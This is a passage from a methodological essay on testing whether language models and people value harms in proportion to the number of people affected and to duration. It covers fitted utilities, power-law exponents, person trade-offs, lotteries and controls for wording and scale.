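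Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates are unstable across contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for the smallest Llama model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Trhlik and colleagues defined exchange rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, so their rates depend on the spacing of the utilities. The rates are also very sensitive to small changes in a utility close to zero. If a utility moves from 0.2 to 0.4, a small change on the scale, every ratio with that utility as the numerator doubles. This may help to explain why the rates for the most unstable 5 per cent of pairs changed at least 38-fold, averaged across the models.

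A change in a ratio of utilities can also differ greatly from the change in quantities. The ratio between the utility of a human life and that of $1 million or $100 million varied 1.89-fold at the median. Trhlik and colleagues describe this as a near doubling of a life's monetary equivalent, which would follow if utility were proportional to money. But if utility rises logarithmically from zero at $1, an outcome with half the utility of $1 million is worth $1,000, and a 1.89-fold rise in its utility makes it worth about $470,000.

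The study shows that nobody should treat one set of fitted utilities as a fixed property of a model. It provides little evidence about how utility changes with the number of lives saved, because its outcomes about human life involve averting one death or adding one year of life in different regions, and the number of people saved doesn't vary.

### Ratings and choices in *AI Wellbeing*

Ren and colleagues' *AI Wellbeing* compares a fitted utility with a bounded rating of the same experiences. According to Williams, they put transcripts of two conversations into a model's context as though it had taken part in both, asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad", and fitted utilities to the answers. Separately, they showed the model one conversation and asked how happy it had felt on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neither happy nor unhappy.

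The two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, so one accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other. The Center for AI Safety, where the work was done, reports that the measures agree more closely in larger models.

Ordinary saturation would not lower the correlation this much. If the ratings were just the utilities squeezed into seven points, both measures would put the experiences in nearly the same order and usually correlate strongly. Severe bunching could explain the low correlation. With normally distributed utilities, we would expect a correlation of 0.47 if the top 5 per cent of experiences received one rating and the rest received the rating below. Without such bunching, the two questions must partly measure different things, or the answers must be noisy. Showing conversations singly in one test and in pairs in the other may also have contributed,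 as it did for ratings of gains and losses.

Ren and colleagues also asked models to compare bundles of experiences, which is one way to find a zero point like the one they report. Williams reports that the answers suggested the distances between utilities are meaningful, as well as their order. This is some support for treating fitted utilities as more than a ranking, though it comes from conversations and not from numbers of people.

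The experiences in the study include clerical work, creative collaboration, abuse from users and attempts to make the model break its rules. Comparing them shows which kinds of conversation a model favours, but not whether an hour of abuse is twice as bad for the model as half an hour, or whether two upset users are twice as bad as one.

### What the choices measure

Williams's main objection is that these choices may not measure anything like pleasure or pain. A model might choose one experience over another because it prefers it, judges it more valuable, has beliefs about its own feelings, or is playing a role. He points out that believing 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 is different from being in a pleasant or unpleasant state.

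Consistent choices don't show that a model contains a quantity corresponding to utility, because a utility function can summarise them even if no such quantity exists. Ren and colleagues did find that a simple formula could estimate utilities from models' internal activity. These estimates predicted choices with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 per cent for utilities fitted directly to the choices. But the researchers didn't test whether altering that activity changed the choices.

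Williams cites later work in which Gilg and colleagues did make this kind of change and steered one model towards tasks it would otherwise have rejected. The method had no effect in a larger model. Even in the first model, removing the relevant pattern of activity left ordinary choices almost unchanged.

The objection matters more for claims about AI welfare than for how a model values extent. If a model ranks 10,000 deaths as worse than 1,000, the ranking is a valuation of the outcomes whether or not the model feels anything. The possibility of role-play is a bigger problem, because a model may give the answer it predicts a decent person would give, yet give no weight to the numbers in other tasks.

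Zhou and Ackerman found a gap of this kind. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and promised that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the work without seeing the promise. When the promised outcome had a high fitted utility, the work won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. A larger difference in utility had no reliable effect, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than no prize.

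When the prompt directly urged the models to try harder, their share of wins rose to 76.8 per cent, so the tasks allowed better work and the judges could recognise it. The failure doesn't show that the models' stated preferences were false, since someone may care about an outcome but doubt that writing a better essay will bring it about. But it means that the choices themselves are the study's only measure of how much more a model values 1,000 lives than one.

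### Duration and delay

Mazeika and colleagues' experiment on time tested how models value outcomes they must wait for, not how they value outcomes that last longer. They offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model would value as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000 after 20 months, money at that delay has a weight of one half.

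GPT-4o's weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve:

weight = 1 / (1 + k × delay)

The constant k controls how quickly the weight falls. The curve generally fit larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers, although the researchers excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a discount curve.

These results don't show that a model neglects duration, because in every choice the model receives money once, and only the date and amount change. A model could discount next year's money heavily and still consider ten days of pain ten times as bad as one day. The weights may also reflect practical facts about money, such as the interest $1,000 could earn in the meantime.

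Delay can nevertheless distort a test of duration, because the later parts of a long outcome are also further away. If an evaluator applies hyperbolic weights to a constant pain that begins now and lasts for time D, the total is proportional to

ln(1 + k × D) / k

This curve is nearly straight when the duration D is short and becomes logarithmic when D is long. If the weight falls to one half at 20 months, ten days of pain count about 9.9 times as much as one day, but ten years count only about four times as much as one year. An evaluator that gives weight to every month could therefore seem to neglect duration, and a researcher would have to estimate its discounting separately to distinguish the two.

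Mazeika and colleagues' utilities for individual wellbeing are closer to a test of duration, because the amounts are in quality-adjusted life years. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 to 10 of these years would add as much utility as going from 10 to 100. But a gain of ten could mean either ten more years in full health or better health over a longer period, so these utilities don't separate duration from intensity. The later years are also further in the future, which adds the effect of delay.

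## How to test whether flat ratings come from the scale or the evaluator

A researcher can find out why an evaluator's ratings are flat by asking about the same numbers of people in several ways and comparing the answers. Each kind of question, or probe, gives an estimate of the exponent b in

value = a × nᵇ

Here n is the number of people affected. As in Stevens's power law, an exponent of 1 means linear scaling, a lower exponent means a flatter curve, and an exponent of 0 means n makes no difference.

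### Four simulated evaluators

Before testing people or language models, a researcher can write four short programs that answer every probe by a known rule, and check that the analysis recovers the right exponents. For example, the outcomes could be 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 people in severe pain for one day.

- The capped evaluator has linear values but a bounded report. It values each outcome in proportion to n, but its rating is 1 + 9n/(n + 400), which flattens towards 10. It reports its values accurately in any format without a top.
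- The square-root evaluator has concave values and an open report. It values each outcome at √n and reports in proportion to that value. On a 1-to-10 scale, its rating is 1 + 9√(n/1,600).
- The number-blind evaluator considers pain equally bad for any number of people and always gives a 7.
- The noisy evaluator has linear values and uses every scale linearly, but its errors grow with n. It is typically off by 30 for 100 people and by 480 for 1,600.

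The other three make only small errors, which don't grow. All four value each group separately and add the results, and they consider relief for n people as good as pain for n people is bad. The table gives their typical answers, with the exponents in brackets.

| Probe | Capped | Square-root | Number-blind | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 100 and 1,600 people | 2.8 and 8.2 (0.5) | 3.3 and 10 (0.5) | 7 and 7 (0) | 1.6 and 10 (1) |
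| How many times worse 1,600 is than 100 | 16 (1) | 4 (0.5) | 1 (0) | 16 (1) |
| Magnitude estimate for 1,600, if 100 people count as 10 | 160 (1) | 40 (0.5) | 10 (0) | 160 (1) |
| People in moderate pain as bad as 100 in severe pain | 400 (1) | 1,600 (0.5) | No number (0) | 400 (1) |
| Size of one group as good to relieve as two groups of 400 | 800 (1) | 1,600 (0.5) | No number (0) | 800 (1) |
| Chance of relieving 800 that is as good as relieving 400 for certain | 50% (1) | 71% (0.5) | 100% (0) | 50% (1) |
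| Utilities fitted to choices, assuming equal spreads | (1) | (0.5) | (0) | (0.37) |

The exponent estimated from ratings is the same for the capped and square-root evaluators, but every other probe distinguishes them. The noisy evaluator looks linear on every probe except the fitted utilities.

### Ratings, ratios and magnitude estimates

The researcher could ask, "On a scale from 1 (nobody is harmed) to 10 (the worst outcome in this study), how bad is it that 400 people are in severe pain for one day? You may use decimals." Because 1 means no harm, the researcher must subtract 1 from each rating before fitting the exponent. Without this step, the noisy evaluator's linear ratings would give an exponent of 0.67.

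The researcher can also test the ratings directly by asking whether an increase from 0 to 400 people in pain is worse than an increase from 400 to 800. The capped evaluator would say the two increases are equally bad. This contradicts its ratings of 5.5 for 400 people and 7 for 800, which imply that the first 400 people matter three times as much as the next 400.

People contradict their ratings in this way too. In *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001), 20 people rated health conditions on a scale from 0 (no impairment) to 100 (blind and deaf). The instructions said that distances on the scale should reflect differences between conditions. Nineteen people said that going from blind to blind and deaf was worse than going from healthy to blind, so they should have put blindness below 50, but nineteen put it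 at 50 or higher.

The ratio probe asks a question whose answer has no upper limit: "In outcome A, 100 people are in severe pain for one day. In outcome B, 1,600 people are in the same pain for one day. How many times worse is B than A?" The exponent relating badness to the number of people is the logarithm of the answer divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two group sizes, which is 16 here. An answer of 4 gives ln 4/ln 16 = 0.5.

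Anyone can answer 16 by dividing 1,600 by 100, without judging how bad either outcome is, so that answer is weak evidence of a linear valuation. An answer of 4 is better evidence of a concave valuation, because that division would not produce it.

People also tend to understate large ratios. In the experiment by Baron and colleagues, people on average judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 times as bad as total blindness, and total blindness to be 0.174 times as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying these figures implies that blindness in one eye is 0.024 times as bad as being blind and deaf, but people who compared those two conditions directly put it at 0.106.

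An evaluator could also understate large ratios between numbers of people. The researcher should ask the evaluator to compare 100 people with 400, 400 with 1,600, and 100 with 1,600. If the answers are ratios of 4, 4 and 10, the two smaller steps give an exponent of 1 but the large one gives 0.83, so the evaluator is understating the large ratio.

For magnitude estimation with a modulus, the question could be: "Call the badness of 100 people in severe pain for one day 10. Using any positive number, how bad is it if 1,600 people have the same pain for one day?" An evaluator may stay too close to the 10, which lowers the exponent. The researcher can check for this by changing the modulus to 7 or 250, which should change all the answers in proportion and leave the exponent the same.

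Making the largest outcome the modulus in some trials also helps. Baron and colleagues found that people gave relatively high numbers to the condition they were judging, whether it was the better or the worse of the two. They suggest that answers above the reference number have no limit, while answers below it can't go past zero, and people avoid getting close to zero. Running trials in both directions lets the researcher see this bias and partly cancel it.

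### Equivalence questions

The next probe is based on the person trade-off, a method health economists use to value treatments. Respondents judge how many outcomes of one kind are as good as a given number of another. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* notes that researchers originally called it the equivalence of numbers.

*When are person tradeoffs valid?* (Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt, 2009) gives the example of someone who finds it equally good to save 500 people who will be blind and to save 100 people who will be in full health. The usual formula assumes that benefits add up across people, so it values saving a blind person at 100/500, or a fifth of the value of saving someone in full health. A square-root valuation of the same answer would give √(100/500), or about 0.45.

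Health economists assume an exponent of 1 and calculate the severity of a condition. To test the exponent, a researcher can turn this round by measuring severity separately:

1. "One person is in severe pain for a day and another is in moderate pain for a day. How many times worse is the severe pain?"
2. "How many people in moderate pain for a day would be as bad as 100 people in severe pain for a day?"

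If the answers are s and m, the exponent is ln s/ln(m/100). Suppose severe pain is four times as bad for one person. A linear evaluator then answers 400 to the second question. A square-root evaluator gives less weight to the number of people, so its answer is higher, at 1,600, because √1,600 is four times √100.

An error in the severity ratio changes the exponent. In a second experiment by Baron and colleagues, the less severe condition was on average 0.47 times as bad as the more severe one on the bounded scale, and 0.35 times as bad on the person trade-off. Taken at face value, these averages give an exponent of 0.72. In their first experiment, however, the milder conditions came out even less bad on magnitude estimates than on the person trade-off, which implies an exponent above 1. The researcher should therefore measure severity in more than one way, including at least one that does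 not use a bounded scale.

Views about fairness can also affect the answers. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first, or who supports limited aggregation, may say that no number of moderate pains is as bad as 100 severe ones. Either person would look number-blind. Using two pains close in severity reduces this problem. The researcher can also ask whether it is worse for 200 people to be in severe pain than for 100, which only a truly number-blind evaluator would deny.

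*Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* uses the person trade-off to test whether people prefer large health gains for a few or small gains for many. Either preference would shift the exponent, even in someone who gives every person equal weight.

Baron and colleagues found some evidence that fairness is not the main source of inconsistent answers. People understated large ratios about as much in the person trade-off as in direct ratio questions, which involve no choice between patients. The researchers think people start from one condition and adjust too little for the other.

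Equivalence questions are also hard to answer. Nord (1995), in *The Person-trade-off Approach to Valuing Health Care Programs*, reviewed his own studies and concluded that the method needs fairly large groups to keep random error acceptable. Five people who filled in a written version for Baron and colleagues consistently gave numbers below the reference number when their answers should have been above it.

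Each probe should have its own session, or its own conversation for a language model, because agreement between probes means little if the evaluator has copied one answer from another. When Baron and colleagues asked each person-trade-off question right after the matching ratio question, 9 of 20 people gave exactly equivalent answers to both, although their earlier trade-off answers had been different.

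### Splitting a group

The splitting test compares two separate groups of n people with one group of 2n: "Programme A relieves severe pain for 400 people in each of two towns. Programme B relieves the same pain for 800 people in one town. Which is better, or are they equally good?" A linear evaluator calls them equal. The square-root evaluator prefers A, because two groups of 400 are worth 40 in total (20 each) and one group of 800 is worth about 28.

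To estimate the exponent, the researcher raises the number of people in programme B until the evaluator finds the two programmes equally good. If this happens at m people, the exponent is ln 2/ln(m/400). For the square-root evaluator, m is 1,600, so the exponent is 0.5.

A person may prefer A simply because it helps both towns. Doctor and colleagues asked 113 students to choose between two health policies for two groups of patients. One policy raised the first group from fair to good health and the second from poor to fair. The other left the first group in fair health and raised the second from poor to good. Both policies left one group in good health and the other in fair health, but most students preferred the one that helped both groups.

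The researcher can reduce the effect of fairness between towns by splitting people in a way that has no social meaning. For example, Programme A might relieve 800 people in one town, 400 with surnames beginning with A to K and 400 with surnames beginning with L to Z. If the preference for two groups disappears, fairness between towns probably caused it.

An evaluator with concave values might also add the two groups together before valuing them, and would then treat 400 plus 400 as equal to 800. An answer of 800 is therefore weak evidence of linear values, but a strong preference for arbitrary splits would be hard to explain without some concavity.

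### Lotteries

The lottery probe replaces the second group with a risk: "Programme A relieves severe pain for 400 people for certain. Programme B has an even chance of relieving 800 people and otherwise relieves nobody. Which is better, or are they equally good?" A linear evaluator that maximises expected utility rates them equally. The square-root evaluator scores A higher, at 20 against an average of about 14 for B.

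The researcher then raises B's chance of success until the evaluator is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at probability p, the exponent is −ln p/ln 2. The square-root evaluator is indifferent at 71 per cent, while the number-blind evaluator accepts B only if success is certain.

When the question is about benefits, an evaluator that dislikes risk gives the same answers as one with concave values. Asking about harms as well can separate the two. Suppose the choice is between 400 people in pain for certain and an even chance of 800 or none. An evaluator that values outcomes by the square root of the number of people prefers the gamble, because its expected badness is about 14, compared with 20 for the certain outcome. An evaluator that values people linearly but dislikes all risk would prefer the certain outcome whether the question is about benefits or harms.

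Another check uses only gambles that save some lives whatever happens. Doctor and colleagues offered an even chance of saving 100 or 80 lives. They then asked how many lives the better result of a second such gamble would have to save for it to be as good as the first, if its worse result saved only 70. They put each person's answer in place of the 100 and asked again. Both increases in the better result make up for the same drop from 80 lives to 70, so they must be worth the same to the respondent, even if the respondent doesn't treat a 50 per cent chance as exactly one half.

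The median answers were 110 and 120, two equal increases of ten, and Doctor and colleagues read many of the answers as risk-neutral. But a square-root evaluator would answer about 112 and 124, so someone who likes round numbers could easily give 110 and 120 under either valuation.

Wider gaps would make the test much clearer. If the first gamble saves 1,000 or 400 people and the second gamble's worse result saves 100, a linear evaluator answers 1,300 and then 1,600, while the square-root evaluator answers about 1,730 and then 2,660.

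### Fitted utilities with held-out numbers

To fit utilities, the researcher asks "Which of these two outcomes would be worse?" about many pairs of outcomes. The outcomes should include "nobody is harmed" as the zero, and other kinds of harm that rank between harms to different numbers of people, so that the fit doesn't depend only on comparisons where the larger number is always judged worse.

The researcher first estimates the utilities of 100, 200, 400 and 800 people from choices that don't involve 1,600, then fits a linear, a power and a logarithmic curve to them. The researcher compares each curve's prediction for 1,600 with the utility estimated from the choices that do involve 1,600.

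A curve can pass this test and still be misleading if the evaluator is noisy. As in the earlier example of growing noise, a fit with equal spreads puts 100 people at 0 and 1,600 at 8.4. The logarithmic curve predicts exactly 8.4 for the held-out number, while a straight line through the first four points predicts 13.4. The logarithmic curve therefore does better on the test, although the evaluator's values are linear.

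Repeated magnitude estimates can reveal noise that grows with the number of people. If the estimates for 1,600 people vary 16 times as much as those for 100, the researcher should estimate a separate spread for each outcome rather than assume equal spreads.

Tests with plain numbers suggest that this will vary between language models. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a Llama model's accuracy at comparing two numbers rose from 75 per cent when the larger was 1.05 times the smaller to 89 per cent when it was three times the smaller. This is what one would expect if errors grow with the size of the numbers. A Mistral model's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference, which fits errors of constant size.

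### Controls for the wording and the scale

Several changes to the questions show whether an evaluator is responding to the number of people or to something else in the text.

- **Number stated indirectly:** "everyone on eight full buses with 50 seats each" means 400 people, but the numeral 400 doesn't appear. If the exponent is near 1 with numerals and much lower with this wording, the evaluator may have been doing arithmetic on the numerals. It may also have failed to multiply 8 by 50, so the researcher should ask separately how many people there are.
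- **Changed units:** four days and 96 hours are the same length of time. If the answer rises when the question switches to hours, the evaluator is responding to the numeral.
- **Irrelevant numbers:** adding "case file 7,412" shouldn't change the answer.
- **Single and joint presentation:** the researcher should show each outcome alone in some trials and all five together in others. If the exponent for ratings rises with joint presentation, as it did for two models in the study by Marks and Vollberg, then the missing comparison caused at least part of the flatness.
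- **Changed endpoints:** a 10 can stand for 16,000 people instead of 1,600.

If the endpoints change, ratings alone can distinguish the capped evaluator from the square-root evaluator. Suppose the capped evaluator responds by stretching its curve tenfold, to 1 + 9n/(n + 4,000). Its exponent for the original five outcomes rises from 0.5 to 0.89, because they now fall on the steep part of the curve. The square-root evaluator's exponent stays at 0.5. The test requires decimal ratings because the capped evaluator's ratings now run only from 1.2 to 3.6.

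If the scale merely had more points, say from 1 to 1,000, and the capped evaluator used the same curve, its exponent would still be 0.5.

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) shows why a researcher should state amounts in more than one way. Models played a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points but brought a stated amount of pain. When the prompt gave the pain as a number, GPT-4o switched to mostly choosing other options once the pain was severe enough. When the prompt described the pain in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", GPT-4o became less likely to choose 3 but made no such switch.

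The same experiment recorded refusals as a separate answer. Claude 3 Opus refused to play 14 per cent of the time for "very intense" pain, 78 per cent for "extremely intense" pain and 8 per cent for "excruciating" pain. If refusals also vary with the number of victims, dropping them could change the shape of the curve. The researcher should report the refusal rate for each outcome and avoid fitting an exponent where that rate is high or changes sharply.

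Software that extracts the answers can also introduce errors. Marks and Vollberg's program recorded the last number in each response, but Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so in 25 of Grok's 2,400 trials the program recorded a number from the explanation. They found the mistakes by checking the stored responses.

### Comparing the exponents

For ratings, magnitude estimates and fitted utilities, the researcher sets "nobody is harmed" as zero and plots the logarithm of each value against the logarithm of n, where the curve a × nᵇ is a straight line with slope b. Ratios, equivalence questions, splits and lotteries each have a formula that gives b directly.

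Researchers already use this kind of fit to study how language models judge sizes. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) fits a separate exponent for each visual variable and distinguishes that fit from a test of whether a model can tell two close values apart.

A single exponent can hide the shape of a curve, so the researcher should also calculate the slope between neighbouring outcomes. For the square-root evaluator, the slope is 0.5 at every step. For the capped evaluator's ratings, it falls from 0.74 between 100 and 200 people to 0.26 between 800 and 1,600, which suggests a ceiling. Marks and Vollberg looked for a ceiling by fitting a tanh curve alongside their power curves.

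They measured uncertainty by resampling whole runs instead of individual answers, because answers from the same run are related. A researcher can do the same with runs or human respondents, recalculate b for every probe in each resample, and see how much the differences between probes vary. It is best to decide beforehand how large a difference matters. A difference of 0.1 in the exponent changes the implied ratio between 100 and 1,600 people by about a third.

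| Pattern of exponents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Well below 1 for ratings, near 1 for all other probes | The scale compresses a linear valuation |
| About the same value between 0 and 1 for every probe | The valuation is concave |
| Near 0 for every probe | Number has almost no effect on the valuation |
| Well below 1 for fitted utilities, near 1 for all other probes | Noise grows with the number of people |
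| Near 1 for ratios and magnitude estimates, but lower for equivalence questions, splits and lotteries | The evaluator does arithmetic on the displayed numbers |
| Differences that fit none of these patterns | No single valuation lies behind the answers |

The last result is a real possibility for language models. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences. They then asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel, and how much the price of one item would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

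If the answers reflect a single set of values, answers to the second kind of question can be calculated from answers to the first. Suppose a user would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200. The first flight's price would then have to rise by $50 to make the two equally attractive. The researchers looked for the set of values that came closest to all the answers, but large disagreements remained, especially between the two kinds of question. Asking each question more times reduces random error but can't remove a disagreement between the averages.

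Every answer was in dollars, so a bounded scale didn't cause these inconsistencies. Disagreement between probes therefore isn't enough to show that the scale causes flat ratings. The open probes must also agree with one another, and the exponent for ratings should change when the scale's endpoints change.

### Repeating the test for duration

To test duration, the researcher fixes the number of people and the intensity of the pain and varies only how long it lasts, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days. The researcher should state in the question that the pain stays equally intense throughout, because an evaluator might otherwise assume that people get used to it. Using short periods also avoids most of the effect of discounting the future. The formulas are the same, with days in place of people.

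Most of the wording can be reused with little change. In a ratio question, the evaluator says how many times worse 16 days of severe pain are than one day. In an equivalence question, the evaluator says how many days of moderate pain would be as bad as four days of severe pain, and the researcher compares the answer with a separate judgment of the two intensities. In a lottery question, the evaluator chooses between four days of relief for certain and an even chance of eight days or none.

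*Trading people versus trading time* gave the same people a time trade-off question, for example about 50 more years of life with paraplegia, and then several person trade-off questions. With the same design, a researcher could compare one evaluator's exponents for duration and extent.

Splitting is harder to interpret for duration. With two four-day episodes a month apart, the person can recover in between but may dread the second. A preference between these and a single eight-day episode may reflect recovery or dread instead of a concave valuation of time.

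The researcher should also check that the evaluator understands the durations. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, both models did no better than chance when they compared lengths of time, although their internal activity represented time in an orderly way. If a model can't identify whether 36 hours or two days is longer, we can't infer how it values duration from its flat ratings.

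Questions that vary both the number of people and the number of days can then test the two exponents. Under the additive rule, 100 people in pain for 16 days are as bad as 1,600 people in pain for one day. If the exponent is 0.5 for people and 1 for days, the first outcome is four times as bad, because √100 × 16 is 160 and √1,600 × 1 is 40.

### Neglect or a considered view

These probes can distinguish an artifact of the scale from a flat valuation, but they can't show why a valuation is flat. Someone who concludes after careful thought that each additional person matters less may give the same answers as someone who only vaguely pictures a crowd. If both people's answers fit an exponent of 0.5 in every probe, more probes of this kind won't distinguish them.

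Asking evaluators to reconsider their answers gives some evidence. Baron and colleagues interviewed 22 people, pointed out contradictions in their answers, and asked whether they could remove these contradictions and still give their honest opinion. Nearly everyone was willing to try. Afterwards, the average gap between their bounded ratings and their person trade-off answers fell from 0.187 to 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1.

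A researcher could similarly tell a square-root evaluator that its answers imply that relieving two separate groups of 400 people is better than relieving 800 together. A person who defends this with a reason probably holds a considered view, while one who changes their answers probably hadn't thought about it. This test works less well for language models, which may change an answer because being questioned suggests it was wrong, or defend it with a reason that played no part in producing it.
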